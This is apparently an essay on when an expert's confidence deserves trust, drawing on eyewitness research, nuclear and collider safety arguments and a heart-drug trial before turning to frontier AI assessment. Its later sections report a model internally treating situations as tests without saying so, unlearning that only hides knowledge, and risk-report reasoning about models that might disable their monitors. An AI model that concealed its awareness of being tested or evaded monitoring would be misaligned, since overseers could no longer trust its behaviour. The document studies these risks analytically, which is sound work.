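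Real lineups may contain the culprit less often. In *Suspect identification accuracy from lineups, in the lab and in the field*, Wixted and Mickes discuss a study with the Houston police that estimated that 65 percent of lineups contained an innocent suspect. At that rate, with the same likelihood ratios, a confident identification would be right about 95 percent of the time and an unconfident one about 49 percent.

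These results look very different from the weak correlations between confidence and accuracy that researchers had reported for years, partly because a weak correlation can mask a useful relationship. Wixted and Wells reanalysed three older experiments in which the correlation averaged only 0.37, and found that accuracy rose from 61 percent at the lowest level of confidence to 97 percent at the highest. Clinicians' confidence is also only modestly correlated with their accuracy, so a few of their most confident judgments might likewise deserve more trust, but this would need to be checked.

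Fillers in a lineup also make identifications of suspects more reliable, without improving the witness's memory, because they expose most mistaken choices. Suppose that 85 percent of confident witnesses' choices are correct, and that the mistakes all come from six-person lineups without the culprit. If the suspect doesn't stand out, five in six of the mistaken choices will fall on fillers, and the police will know they are wrong. Out of 100 choices, that leaves 85 correct identifications and 2.5 identifications of innocent suspects, so an identification of a suspect is right 97 percent of the time.

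A witness's confidence is much weaker evidence when the police break the rules for lineups. In one experiment, witnesses at the top of the confidence scale were right every time with fair lineups but only 80 percent of the time when the suspect stood out. Praise such as "Good, you identified the suspect" also makes mistaken witnesses much surer and changes how sure they remember being at the start.

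Jennifer Thompson took nearly five minutes to pick out Ronald Cotton from a set of photographs and then said, "I think this is the guy." The police encouraged her, and by the trial in 1985 she was certain. Cotton spent more than ten years in prison before DNA evidence proved his innocence. This pattern is common: in 92 of 161 cases where a witness confidently identified an innocent person in court, there was evidence that the witness had not been confident at first, according to BBC Science Focus' *Decades of research say eyewitness testimony can't be trusted*.

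Researchers still dispute how far the finding extends. Loftus and Greenspan (2017) question how often real police work meets such good conditions. *Using live-action 360-degree video to assess the impact of exposure duration* (2025) reports that the predicted link between confidence and accuracy did not hold in its experiment with children and adults. But too few of the adults were highly confident for the researchers to plot the relationship for them, which makes the result weak evidence against the earlier studies of adults.

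### Borrowing a record

The eyewitness research shows that a track record can belong to a class of people, such as trained fingerprint examiners, or to a procedure, such as a fair lineup, as well as to the person speaking. When a witness has never identified anyone before, the results of the many people whom researchers tested in the same way can serve as the track record.

A record borrowed from other people's tests is useful only to the extent that those tests resemble the case. Accuracy measured for witnesses' first statements doesn't carry over to what a witness says at trial two years later. An examiner who has a smudged print can't rely on results from clear ones. If accuracy varies a lot within a group, the average may be a poor guide to any one member, which is why PCAST wants laboratories to test each examiner separately. Those tests have to be hard enough to reveal differences,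 but the president of the leading American testing company has said that "easy tests are favored by the community."

An AI assessor with no personal record could also rely on the record of other assessors who use the same procedure. Researchers would have to define the procedure, ask many assessors to apply it to models whose dangerous abilities the researchers already knew, and count the mistakes. The assessor's confidence could then carry weight for models similar to those in the test.

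## When can understanding of a mechanism replace a track record?

Engineers regularly promise that an untried design, such as a new bridge, will work the first time anyone builds it. They use the laws of physics and the tested properties of materials to calculate how the parts will behave together, then make the structure stronger than the calculation requires.

This can work better than a record. If a steel beam rests on a support at each end and carries an even load, the sag in the middle is

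sag = 5 × *w* × *L*⁴ / (384 × *E* × *I*)

Here *w* is the load per metre, *L* is the length, *E* is the stiffness of steel, and *I* depends on the shape of the beam's cross-section. Doubling the length makes the sag 16 times as large. If a 10-metre beam sags by 5 millimetres, a 20-metre beam with the same cross-section and load per metre will sag by 80 millimetres. A record of a hundred 10-metre beams, none of which sagged by more than 6 millimetres, would badly mislead someone about the longer beam.

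The margin covers errors of size, such as slightly weak steel or heavier lorries than expected. It helps much less if the engineers left something out altogether. Lord Kelvin calculated from the Earth's temperature and the way it conducts heat that the planet was between 20 and 40 million years old. *Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) explains that he left out radioactivity, which also heats the Earth but was then unknown. The Earth is about 4.5 billion years old, more than a hundred times Kelvin's upper figure.

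Engineers therefore test their designs when they can. Aircraft manufacturers have equations for the flow of air, but they still test new designs in wind tunnels, as Shiffrin, Stigler and Keil (2026) note in *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences*.

### Could a bomb set fire to the air?

Sometimes a trial would be too dangerous. In 1942 the physicist Edward Teller warned colleagues that an atomic bomb might heat the air enough for nitrogen nuclei to fuse. This would release more heat and cause more fusion, which might spread through the whole atmosphere. Hans Bethe, who led the theory division at Los Alamos, estimated that this was very unlikely. But according to Wiescher and Langanke's *Manhattan Project astrophysics* (2024), nobody could rule it out because nobody had measured how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse. The first test went ahead in July 1945.

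A year later, Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller set out the argument in a classified report, LA-602. The reaction can spread only if fusion releases energy faster than the hot air loses it, so they compared the two rates:

1. For the energy gained, they made assumptions that favoured disaster. They treated every sufficiently energetic collision between nitrogen nuclei as a fusion, and assumed that each one released as much energy as the most productive reaction.
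2. For the energy lost, they calculated how fast the hot nuclei would pass energy to electrons, which would give it off as X-rays. Air is transparent to these X-rays, so the energy would escape.
3. They divided the loss by the gain and called the result the safety factor. If it is above 1, the reaction dies out.

The loss was larger at every temperature they considered, although the safety factor shrank as the air got hotter. Reaching the dangerous temperatures would also take a bomb larger than 1,000 cubic metres, according to a passage quoted in Discover's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon*.

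The argument relied on laws that physicists had tested in other settings, such as the electrical repulsion between nuclei. Nobody had measured the fusion rate of nitrogen, so the argument used a figure that was almost certainly too high. Experimenters at Oak Ridge National Laboratory measured the rate in the 1950s and found that it was lower. *Nuclear physics of Alex Zhao's comment* says that nitrogen nuclei probably never fuse even half as readily as the report assumed.

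Konopinski, Marvin and Teller still did not claim certainty. They mentioned a "distant possibility" that some more complicated kind of burning could sustain itself, and they called further work "highly desirable" because the argument was complex and lacked a satisfactory experimental basis.

### The bomb that was twice as big as predicted

In the Castle Bravo test on 1 March 1954, the United States exploded a hydrogen bomb at Bikini in the Pacific. Its designers at Los Alamos predicted an explosion of 6 to 7 megatons, but it reached 15, according to Los Alamos National Laboratory's *66 years ago*. Fallout spread over 7,000 square miles. It reached islanders, servicemen and a Japanese fishing boat, and one of the fishermen died.

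The usual explanation is that the fuel contained two kinds of lithium and the designers overlooked the contribution of one of them, lithium-7. Ord and colleagues use this as an example of a model that left something out, and Brookings' *Castle Bravo* also says the designers underestimated the lithium fuel.

Bates and Chadwick, two Los Alamos scientists, report that this explanation is false in *Lithium Neutron Cross Sections During the Manhattan Project* (2024). According to their modern calculations, lithium-7 added little to the explosion. Scientists at Livermore, another American weapons laboratory, got similar results with their own software. Bates and Chadwick suspect some other fault in the original calculations, perhaps in the description of materials under extreme conditions, but think the real reason may never be fully understood.

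The lithium story was wrong about the size of the effect, which nobody could check without a detailed calculation. It was easy to believe because lithium-7 does produce fusion fuel when fast neutrons hit it, and nobody had studied this reaction in detail before the test. The estimate of how often the reaction happens rose more than sixfold between March and July 1954, and the story even appears in internal Los Alamos documents.

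Physicists understood both the atmosphere and the bomb well, but the questions they had to answer were different. For the atmosphere, they only had to show that one quantity was larger than another, and they could overestimate the danger to be safe. For Castle Bravo, they had to predict the size of the explosion, so an error in either direction would make the prediction wrong. Anyone who had prepared for three times the predicted explosion would have been ready for the actual 15 megatons.

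### When the argument itself may be wrong

Suppose an expert calculates that the chance of some catastrophe is one in a billion. Ord and colleagues point out that this is only the probability of the catastrophe if the expert's argument is sound. If X is the catastrophe and A means that the argument is sound, the listener should use this formula:

P(X) = P(X|A) × P(A) + P(X|not A) × P(not A)

P(X|A) is the expert's figure of one in a billion, and P(X|not A) is the probability of catastrophe if the argument is flawed. Ord and colleagues suppose that the argument has a one in a thousand chance of being flawed, and that if it is, the catastrophe has a one in a thousand chance of happening. Multiplying these chances gives one in a million. Adding the expert's figure hardly changes this, so the total probability is about a thousand times the expert's figure.

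With the same assumptions about flaws, other figures from the expert would give these results:

| Expert's figure | Probability after allowing for flaws |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 1 in 100 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 9,900 |
| 1 in a million | 1 in 500,000 |
| 1 in a billion | 1 in 999,000 |
| 1 in 10⁴⁰ | 1 in a million |

Once the expert's figure is well below one in a million, lowering it further gives the listener almost no extra reassurance. Instead, the expert has to show that the argument is less likely to be flawed, or that a flaw would matter less.

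Serious flaws in published research are fairly common. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 biomedical papers if every paper got as much scrutiny as those in top journals. An argument can go wrong in its theory, as Kelvin's did, in the model that applies the theory to the case, or in the calculation. In 1999, NASA lost a Mars spacecraft because one piece of software used imperial units and another expected metric ones. If the theory, model and calculation each have a 99.9 percent chance of being right, the whole argument has about a 99.7 percent chance.

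When an expert puts the probability of catastrophe at one in a billion, allowing for mistakes can raise that figure much more than it can lower it. Ord and colleagues admit that their own reasoning could also be flawed. But even if there is a 90 percent chance that the listener should take the expert's figure at face value, the remaining 10 percent raises the probability to about one in ten million.

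The hardest number to estimate is P(X|not A), the chance of catastrophe if the argument is flawed. A mistake in an argument that a bridge is safe doesn't mean the bridge will fall, and many mistakes don't affect the conclusion. If this chance were one in a million instead of one in a thousand, the total in the example would be only two in a billion. The listener therefore also needs to judge how plausible the danger would be without the expert's argument.

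### The safety of particle colliders

Before a collider started at Brookhaven National Laboratory, some people worried that it might create "strange matter", which could convert the Earth into more of itself. Physicists replied that cosmic rays, fast particles from space, have been causing similar collisions for billions of years. One influential analysis used this to put the risk below two in a billion per year. The analysis had about 30 steps, so an error rate of just 1 in 10,000 per step would give it a 0.3 percent chance of containing a mistake.

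In 2005, after the collider had run for five years, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed out a flaw in the argument. The Earth's survival is weaker evidence than it seems, because even if such disasters were common, anyone asking the question would have to be on a planet that had survived. They corrected for this and put the risk below one in a trillion per year, which was lower than the original limit.

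The fear about the Large Hadron Collider in Geneva was that it would create a black hole. In a talk, the physicist Michelangelo Mangano spoke of probabilities below 1 in 10⁴⁰, according to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), which objects that such a number is far more likely to be wrong than the disaster is to happen. Mangano's 2008 paper with Steven Giddings is more convincing, although it gives no probability at all. It has three main arguments:

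1. Several physical theories imply that such small black holes would evaporate at once.
2. If they didn't evaporate, cosmic rays should already have made some on Earth. For the collider's black holes to be dangerous when the natural ones were harmless, they would have to lose their electric charge quickly. Known physics suggests that black holes unable to evaporate couldn't do this either.
3. If they could, they would either take longer to consume the Earth than the planet would naturally last, or they would have destroyed certain dense stars that astronomers can see are still there.

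Each argument guards against errors in the ones before it. If each had a 1 in 100 chance of being flawed and the flaws were independent, the chance that all three were flawed would be 1 in a million. The real chance is probably higher, because the arguments rely on some of the same physics.

Ord and colleagues thought this was still not enough. If society would accept a risk equivalent to 1,000 expected deaths, then in a world of 6.5 billion people the chance of destroying the Earth would have to be below about 1.5 in 10 million. Even if the safety case had only a 1 in 10,000 chance of being flawed, the chance of disaster given a flaw would have to be below 0.15 percent, and they said nobody had provided a good argument for such a low figure.

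The arithmetic is right, but 0.15 percent may be less demanding than it sounds. To cause a disaster, the collider would have to make black holes that fail to evaporate, lose their charge and grow quickly, and there would have to be some other reason why the stars survived. A mistake in the argument about evaporation wouldn't make all the other conditions true.

### Drugs that did what doctors intended

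A mechanism can mislead even when much of it is correct, as an example from medicine shows. Heart attack survivors who have frequent extra heartbeats are more likely to die suddenly. Suppressing the extra beats therefore seemed likely to save lives, and many doctors prescribed drugs to do so.

The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial tested this idea. According to *Preliminary report* (1989), researchers recruited 2,309 patients with at least six extra heartbeats an hour and tried them on one of three drugs. Only the 1,727 patients whose extra beats the drugs suppressed entered the main trial, which randomly assigned them to the active drug or a placebo. Over an average of ten months, 56 of 730 patients taking encainide or flecainide died (7.7 percent), compared with 22 of 725 taking a placebo (3.0 percent). This is about one extra death for every 22 patients treated, and the researchers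 stopped giving the two drugs. The final count was 63 deaths among 755 patients on the drugs and 26 among 743 on placebo, according to Journal Watch's *Final report CAST study* (1991).

The drugs had reduced extra heartbeats in every patient in this comparison, as doctors intended. But the doctors were wrong to assume that fewer extra beats would mean fewer deaths.

The drugs' track record hadn't revealed the problem either. According to *The cardiac arrhythmia suppression trial* (1990), drug companies already had data on more than 3,000 patients who had taken the two drugs, with no sign of this harm. One likely reason is that people with heart disease often die anyway, so extra deaths are hard to notice without similar patients on a placebo for comparison. *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease* argues that doctors have also wrongly extended the trial's result to people with heart conditions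 that weren't included in the trial.

### Does a causal claim need both kinds of evidence?

In 2007 the philosophers Federica Russo and Jon Williamson argued that establishing a cause in medicine takes both a correlation between the supposed cause and the effect and evidence of a mechanism that links them. A correlation alone may be misleading. For example, places with more storks may also have more births, even though storks don't cause births.

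Russo and Williamson supported this view, known as the Russo-Williamson thesis, with historical cases. In the nineteenth century, Ignaz Semmelweis had evidence that antiseptic procedures prevented deaths from childbed fever, but other doctors rejected it, arguably because germ theory wasn't yet available to explain it.

Howick (2011), in *Exposing the Vanities—and a Qualified Defense—of Mechanistic Reasoning*, draws the opposite lesson, arguing that a well-controlled trial can be enough by itself and can overrule reasoning from a mechanism, as it did with the heart drugs. Many mothers and babies died because doctors waited for an explanation. Doctors also used aspirin for a century before anyone knew how it relieved pain, and they still use general anaesthesia without fully understanding how it works.

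Williamson replied that the thesis requires evidence that a mechanism exists, not knowledge of how it works, and that a trial could provide this evidence. But if a trial can provide both kinds of evidence, the thesis gives doctors little reason to doubt a good trial whose result they can't explain. So Howick's criticism is right in practice, though a mechanism can still help when trials are weak or might not apply to a new group of patients. Wilde and Parkkinen argue, for instance, that the International Agency for Research on Cancer uses mechanisms to extrapolate reliably.

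Howick thinks a mechanism can also be enough without a trial of the final outcome. A large goitre, a swelling of the thyroid gland, can press on the windpipe and make breathing difficult. Studies had already shown that radiotherapy shrinks goitres and is generally safe, so it should help these patients breathe, at least in the longer term. Researchers ran a trial anyway and found that it did, but Howick questions whether that trial was ethical.

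### A separate ground or a borrowed record?

In the goitre example, the understanding of the mechanism relies on earlier trials, just as the bridge engineer's calculation relies on earlier tests of steel. This suggests that understanding a mechanism is a kind of track record, built by testing parts and laws rather than whole systems.

Understanding a mechanism can support confidence in something new largely because its parts have track records of their own. A bridge may be the first of its kind but use steel of a type that has been tested many times. Tests of the parts don't show how they will behave together, though. The heart drugs suppressed extra beats, and patients with extra beats were at greater risk, but the inference that the drugs would therefore save lives was wrong, and patients died as a result. Confidence in the whole also requires knowing how the parts affect one another and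 whether the list of parts is complete.

Knowledge of a mechanism can have its own track record. Engineers have used the beam equation on many different structures and compared its predictions with the results. For a listener who can't follow the calculation, the most useful evidence may be how often predictions made in the same way about other things, before they were built, turned out to be right.

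### Telling understanding from a plausible story

An expert's claim to understand something is not enough, because people overestimate their own understanding. In 2002 the psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil asked people to rate how well they understood 48 everyday items, such as zips and can openers. Participants then wrote step-by-step explanations of how four of the items work, answered a question that tested their understanding, and read an expert's explanation. *Understanding, fast and shallow* reports that participants rated their understanding lower after trying to explain the items. They overestimated their knowledge of mechanisms more than their knowledge of facts, film plots or procedures such as cooking pasta.

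One possible reason is that people confuse knowing how to use a device with knowing how its parts work, as *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* suggests. Someone skilled at getting useful answers from an AI model could make the same mistake. Experts can also overestimate their understanding. *The Curse of Expertise* (2016) found that well-educated people were generally accurate about what they could explain, but overestimated their ability to explain topics in the field they had studied. It attributes this to their not realising how much detail they had forgotten.

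The cases in this section suggest some questions for an expert who claims to understand a mechanism:

1. Can they predict what will happen in changed conditions? Shiffrin and colleagues describe how Isaac Newton correctly calculated which of three dice outcomes was most likely, but gave an explanation that would have produced wrong answers for slightly different problems. Heck (2026), in *Uncovering Illusions of Understanding*, recommends that scientists register their predictions in advance, which can expose gaps in what they know.
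2. Has anyone tested every link, up to the outcome that matters? For the heart drugs, this meant counting deaths as well as heartbeats.
3. Have they looked for other ways the same cause could affect the outcome? Howick notes that at least 67 drugs sometimes worsen the condition they are meant to treat.
4. Can they say what would have to be different for the answer to change? In 1979 two Livermore physicists, Thomas Weaver and Lowell Wood, calculated that a nuclear reaction could spread through the oceans if they contained twenty times as much deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen, and someone set off a bomb of 20 million megatons.
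5. Do other people get the same answer independently? The Livermore check on Castle Bravo is a good example, because the scientists there used their own software.

An expert may have good reasons for one claim about a system but not for another. A bomb designer in 1954 could have been justifiably sure that the air would not catch fire without having good reason to be sure that the explosion would stay below 10 megatons.

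## Do experts on frontier AI have either ground?

AI experts, like the bomb designer of 1954, have good reasons for some claims and poor ones for others. The case against taking an assessor's 95 percent confidence at face value assumed that assessors of a new AI system may have neither an understanding of its mechanism nor a relevant track record. Research from 2025 and 2026 mostly supports that assumption for broad judgments about safety, but many narrower judgments have better support.

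### What researchers understand about a model

Developers know a model's architecture exactly, meaning the sequence of calculations that turns a question into an answer, and they know how they trained it. Training adjusts billions of numbers inside the model a little at a time, first so that it predicts text better and later so that it gives the kinds of answers its developers want. Developers can read every one of these numbers while the model is working, but they mostly can't explain why the numbers make it act as it does. In late 2025, the front page of *Transformer Circuits Thread*, where Anthropic publishes research on the inner workings of models, still said that "nobody really knows how they work internally."

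This kind of research is called interpretability, and it has explained some narrow behaviours well. Goel, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *Circuits Updates*, gave Claude 3.5 Haiku 129 two-choice questions, and it answered them all correctly. When they added a sentence suggesting that the user wanted to do harm, it got only 48.1 percent right, about the same as guessing. They traced the problem to two kinds of internal activity, one linked to detecting harm and the other to refusing requests, which together stopped the model from attending to the correct answer. Weakening a single refusal feature raised accuracy to 93 percent.

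That is good evidence of understanding, because the researchers changed the supposed cause and the behaviour changed as they expected. But it covers one behaviour in one older model, and Goel and colleagues ask readers to treat it like preliminary results at a lab meeting.

Interpretability can also reveal what a model's answers don't. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) introduces a tool that describes a model's internal activity in plain English. One copy of the model writes the description, and another tries to reconstruct the original activity from it. In pre-release checks on Claude Opus 4.6, the tool found cases in which the model's internal activity represented the situation as a test but its answers didn't mention this. Training rewards accurate reconstruction and doesn't directly reward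 truthful descriptions, so the researchers confirmed these findings by other methods.

In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) tested methods of "unlearning", which is training meant to make a model forget hazardous knowledge, in this case about cybersecurity. Most of the methods seemed to hide the knowledge rather than remove it. An assessor who saw only the model's wrong answers could easily conclude that the knowledge was gone.

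### Would understanding the parts be enough?

The most optimistic researchers think models are much easier to understand than the field has assumed. A neuron is a small unit that responds more strongly to some inputs than others. Early work suggested that many neurons responded to several unrelated things. The best-known example, from an image model, responded to both cats' faces and the fronts of cars. In 2023, a project at OpenAI could interpret only about 1.7 percent of a language model's neurons, even by its most generous measure.

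Cammarata, who started that project, now thinks the early evidence was misleading. *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* reports preliminary audits of the language model Qwen3-32B, done at the interpretability company Goodfire. Roughly 90 percent of the neuron responses had one main job, about 7 percent had two related jobs, and 2 to 4 percent remained unexplained. Cammarata calls the essay a working hypothesis and says the figures depend on what counts as one job.

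If Cammarata is right, the premise about mechanism is weaker than it looked a few years ago. But in a model with a million neurons, the remaining 2 to 4 percent would still be 20,000 to 40,000 neurons that nobody understands. More importantly, an assessor could know what each neuron responds to without knowing what they will all do together in a new situation. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, a forum reply to Goodfire by testingthewaters (2026), adds that nobody outside the leading companies knows whether the results apply to models whose architecture is secret. It also argues that how easy a model is to interpret depends on the data researchers use. That matters because the inputs that worry an assessor most may be unlike any that researchers have tried.

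The companies' own interpretability teams have lowered their ambitions for now. Anthropic's team used to focus on fully understanding the mechanisms of models, but over the past year it has moved towards research that could help with safety immediately or within 18 months, according to *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026). *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar change by Google DeepMind's team. Researchers from both companies also contributed to *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025), a long catalogue of unsolved problems.

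Full understanding may still be possible despite these changes. Lindsey's reasons include the urgency of present problems, such as models that attacked real computer systems and models that do more of their reasoning without writing it down. But an assessor who must judge a model now can't wait for a complete explanation of how it works.

Lindsey also says that alignment training, meant to make a model behave as its developers intend, "often generalizes poorly". Efforts to shape Claude's character often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts. So even someone who knows exactly how a developer trained a model to behave well may be unable to predict its behaviour in situations the training didn't cover.

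### Predicting averages without explaining behaviour

Scaling laws are a middle case. They are formulas for how a model's average error in predicting text falls as developers use more computing power, more data and larger models. If each tenfold increase in computing power removes 20 percent of the remaining avoidable error, then about 51 percent (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8) is left after three such increases. Developers can use these formulas to estimate a large model's average error before they pay to train it.

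An expert who makes such a prediction has a real basis for confidence, but it is closer to a track record than to an engineer's understanding of a beam, because researchers fit the curve to results from earlier models without explaining how any of them works. Average error is also a poor guide to how a model behaves, which is what an assessor most needs to know. A model that behaves dangerously in one conversation out of a million will have almost the same average error as one that never does. Two models with the same average error can also behave very differently after their developers train them to follow instructions.

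### When experienced programmers misjudged AI

Some of the best evidence on the accuracy of AI experts comes from METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial in which METR recruited 16 programmers with an average of five years' experience on their own software projects. The programmers listed real jobs that needed doing, such as fixing bugs, and estimated how long each would take with and without AI. METR then decided at random whether to allow AI for each job, but never required the programmers to use it.

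The programmers completed 246 jobs. METR also asked 54 experts in machine learning and 34 in economics to predict the result, after giving them details of the study and offering to pay more for more accurate predictions. Here is what everyone's answers imply for a job that takes 100 minutes without AI:

| Source | Time with AI |
|---|---|
| Economics experts' forecast | 61 minutes |
| Machine learning experts' forecast | 62 minutes |
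| Programmers' forecast beforehand | 76 minutes |
| Programmers' estimate afterwards | 80 minutes |
| Measured result | 119 minutes |

The programmers still believed that AI had made them faster after it had slowed them down, probably because nobody could see how long the same job would have taken without it. The doctors who prescribed the heart drugs had a similar problem. Screen recordings showed that programmers who could use AI spent less of their time writing code and looking things up, and more of it instructing the AI, waiting for it and checking its work. Some said using AI took less effort, which people might easily mistake for saving time.

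This was a small trial of programmers working on large, mature projects they knew well. Becker and colleagues warn that the result may not apply to other settings or later models, and AI has improved enormously since early 2025. METR published a follow-up in February 2026, but according to *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on programming with AI, METR worried about selection effects and called the results from newly recruited developers "very weak evidence". For example, if people who rely heavily on AI won't join a study that sometimes forbids it, the participants won't be typical.

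The 19 percent slowdown is therefore a poor estimate of how today's tools affect speed, but the trial is still good evidence that people can use a technology for many hours without noticing whether it saves them time.

Experience at work can also mislead people because one person may get the benefit while someone else deals with the problems. *Vibe Coding* describes data from the company Faros AI on 22,000 developers. By May 2026 individual developers were still getting more done, but the time spent reviewing code, the number of bugs per developer and the number of incidents per code change had all grown several times faster than those gains. A developer who writes code twice as quickly may not notice that a colleague now spends much longer reviewing it.

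### Forecasts of AI progress

Experts also have a growing record of AI forecasts, and it is not very good. The Forecasting Research Institute's LEAP panel collects predictions from AI experts, members of the public and superforecasters, who have the best records at predicting world events. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compares these and other forecasts with 18 months of results. AI experts expected too little progress, though they did better than the superforecasters and the public. Todd, who is on the panel and was more optimistic than most, predicted that models would score 32 percent on the mathematics test FrontierMath by the end of 2026, but they had reached 94 percent by September. In a December 2024 survey, the median AI researcher expected AI to take until about 2054 to solve a famous open problem in mathematics, such as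 one of the Millennium Prize problems. AI solved one of those in September 2026, with a computer-checked proof, and by October it had solved hundreds of other important open problems. Some forecasters expected too much progress. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, found that measurable progress was running at about 65 percent of the pace in their own scenario, an estimate they later revised to about 75 percent. Many of these errors have a common cause, since progress sped up after 2024 and forecasters didn't know whether the faster trend would last, so there were fewer independent failures than the number of missed forecasts suggests. But the record is still a good reason to allow for surprises when an expert predicts what next year's models will be able to do.

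### When experts can only check against each other

Many judgments in AI safety can't yet be scored against an outcome. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) studied one of these, the choice between proposals for safety research. They had Claude Opus 4.6 write the proposals and asked experienced researchers to score them. Researchers who disagreed discussed their scores before revising them. Baig and colleagues then used the researchers' stated confidence to select 92 pairs of proposals with a clear preference.

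Human researchers would agree with the preferred choice an estimated 77 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for random guessing and 60 percent for the AI model Claude Fable 5. So a researcher would disagree almost one time in four, even on pairs chosen because they produced high agreement. Researchers would probably disagree more often about ordinary pairs.

If researchers are equally likely to disagree with the benchmark whichever proposal it ranks higher, then one researcher's choice of proposal A has a likelihood ratio of about 3.3 (77/23) for the claim that the benchmark also ranks A higher. But this doesn't establish whether A would produce better research. The researchers may agree because they can recognise good proposals, or because they have read the same papers and share the same tastes. Baig and colleagues acknowledge that they have to treat human judgment as the right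 answer because tasks like this are so hard to verify.

Judgments about experiments are easier to check, because someone can run the experiments. *TasteVal* (2026) compares AI systems with human experts on this kind of research taste. A researcher who wrote down which experiments would work before anyone ran them could build a useful track record, at least for experiments that are practical to run.

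### Which judgments get corrected?

The Kahneman-Klein conditions for trusting intuition include quick and clear feedback, and experts on AI get this for some tasks. Someone who tries to trick a model into ignoring its safeguards sees at once whether it worked. Researchers can also measure how often a model flatters or deceives users in a standard test, change its training, and run the test again. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) used such tests for ten kinds of bad behaviour. AI agents found better ways of reducing it than 28 experienced researchers who were given up to eight hours. Starting the agents off with the humans' ideas didn't help.

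The experts' disappointing result is useful because it shows that feedback on this task can confirm expertise or expose its limits. However, each test is only a stand-in for the behaviour that matters. A researcher who keeps getting better scores on a deception test has learned how to improve those scores, but may not have learned how to make a model honest when nobody is testing it.

frmsaul (2026), in *Hillclimbing AISafetyResearchBench*, contrasts tasks that have an easily checked score with harder questions, such as whether a safety technique will keep working on smarter models. Nobody can get direct feedback on that question until the smarter models exist. Judging whether a model is deceptive can be difficult even afterwards, since Baig and colleagues point out that it depends on accurately working out what the model believes and intends.

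Release decisions also limit what an assessor's track record can show. If an assessor predicts that a model would cause serious harm and the company doesn't release it, nobody finds out whether the prediction was right. The record therefore contains outcomes mostly for models that assessors called safe. It can reveal some dangerous models that they missed, but not how many of their warnings were false alarms. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, raises a related concern about AI forecasters. They now match or beat the best humans on traditional questions, but researchers still need to learn how far that success carries over to other kinds, including questions about what would happen if some condition were met.

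### What daily use teaches

People who work with AI models every day might object that this evidence leaves out most of what they know. They have seen thousands of answers and often have a good sense of which requests a model will handle badly. Much of this knowledge is probably real, even if nobody has written it down or scored it.

The METR trial partly supports the objection. The programmers' estimates of how long jobs would take correlated with the actual times at 0.64 for jobs with AI and 0.59 for jobs without it. So the programmers were fairly good at telling long jobs from short ones, although they were wrong about whether AI would help.

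Someone whose job is to break models' safeguards may have even better grounds for confidence. If they say a trick works on a particular model, they have probably tried it many times, and other people can try it too. An interpretability researcher who has traced a behaviour and changed it by adjusting the model can also be confident about that behaviour under similar conditions. It would be a mistake to dismiss these claims just because nobody understands the whole model.

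But everyday use of a model mostly teaches experts how it behaves in everyday situations. A model might behave well in every conversation an expert has had with it and still do something dangerous when it gets unusual instructions or access to a computer system that the expert never tried. In a passage that testingthewaters quotes, Elhage and colleagues observe that creators and users routinely discover new abilities in large models even years after training. These people had plenty of experience with the models but hadn't learned about those abilities from it.

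The premise that AI experts have neither ground is therefore too sweeping. It is true of some of their judgments and false of others:

| Judgment | Possible track record | Understanding of the mechanism |
|---|---|---|
| This trick gets past this model's safeguards | Strong, because anyone can repeat the attempt | Often unnecessary |
| This internal feature causes this behaviour | Good, if changing the feature has the predicted effect | Good for the behaviour tested |
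| A larger model will have a certain average error | Useful, if the scaling law has predicted similar models well | Little |
| Next year's models will reach a certain score | Growing, but with large errors so far | Little |
| AI saves experienced programmers time | Poor without a comparison group | Partial |
| This safety proposal is better than that one | Mostly agreement among colleagues | Depends on the proposal |
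| This model will behave safely in new situations | Sparse and one-sided | Too limited to predict most behaviour |

The same expert may make several of these judgments in one report, and may sound equally sure of all of them.

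## Does being right about earlier models validate judgment about the next?

People who assess AI models seldom learn whether a safety verdict was right, but they do have experience with earlier models. One natural inference, the continuity argument, is that a new model is safe if it closely resembles one that millions of people have used without disaster. The strength of this argument depends on how similar the new model is to the earlier ones and how closely people monitored those.

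### How Anthropic has used the argument

Anthropic publishes reports on the risk that its Claude models might contribute to a catastrophe. One worry is that a model might have a dangerous goal of its own and pursue it consistently, for example by looking for chances to disable the systems that monitor it. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in February, argued that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to have such a goal. Part of the case went like this:

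1. People had used earlier models, including Opus 4.5, so widely and for such important work that a dangerous goal would probably have produced warning signs.
2. Anthropic had seen no such signs.
3. Opus 4.6 was similar to Opus 4.5 in its training and abilities.
4. Opus 4.6 was therefore very unlikely to have a dangerous goal either.

Anthropic said this was "not a fully general form of argument" and could not be used to show in advance that all its future models would be safe. It works only if an older model had similar training and was not dramatically less capable, and if people looked hard for warning signs in that model without finding any significant ones. Anthropic combined the argument with test results and evidence that Opus 4.6 was bad at hiding things, and said that none of these was enough alone.

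Anthropic had limited its conclusions in a similar way before. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) found a very low but not negligible risk from the models of summer 2025. It set conditions for extending its conclusions to later models. Opus 4.1 met them, but Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 did not.

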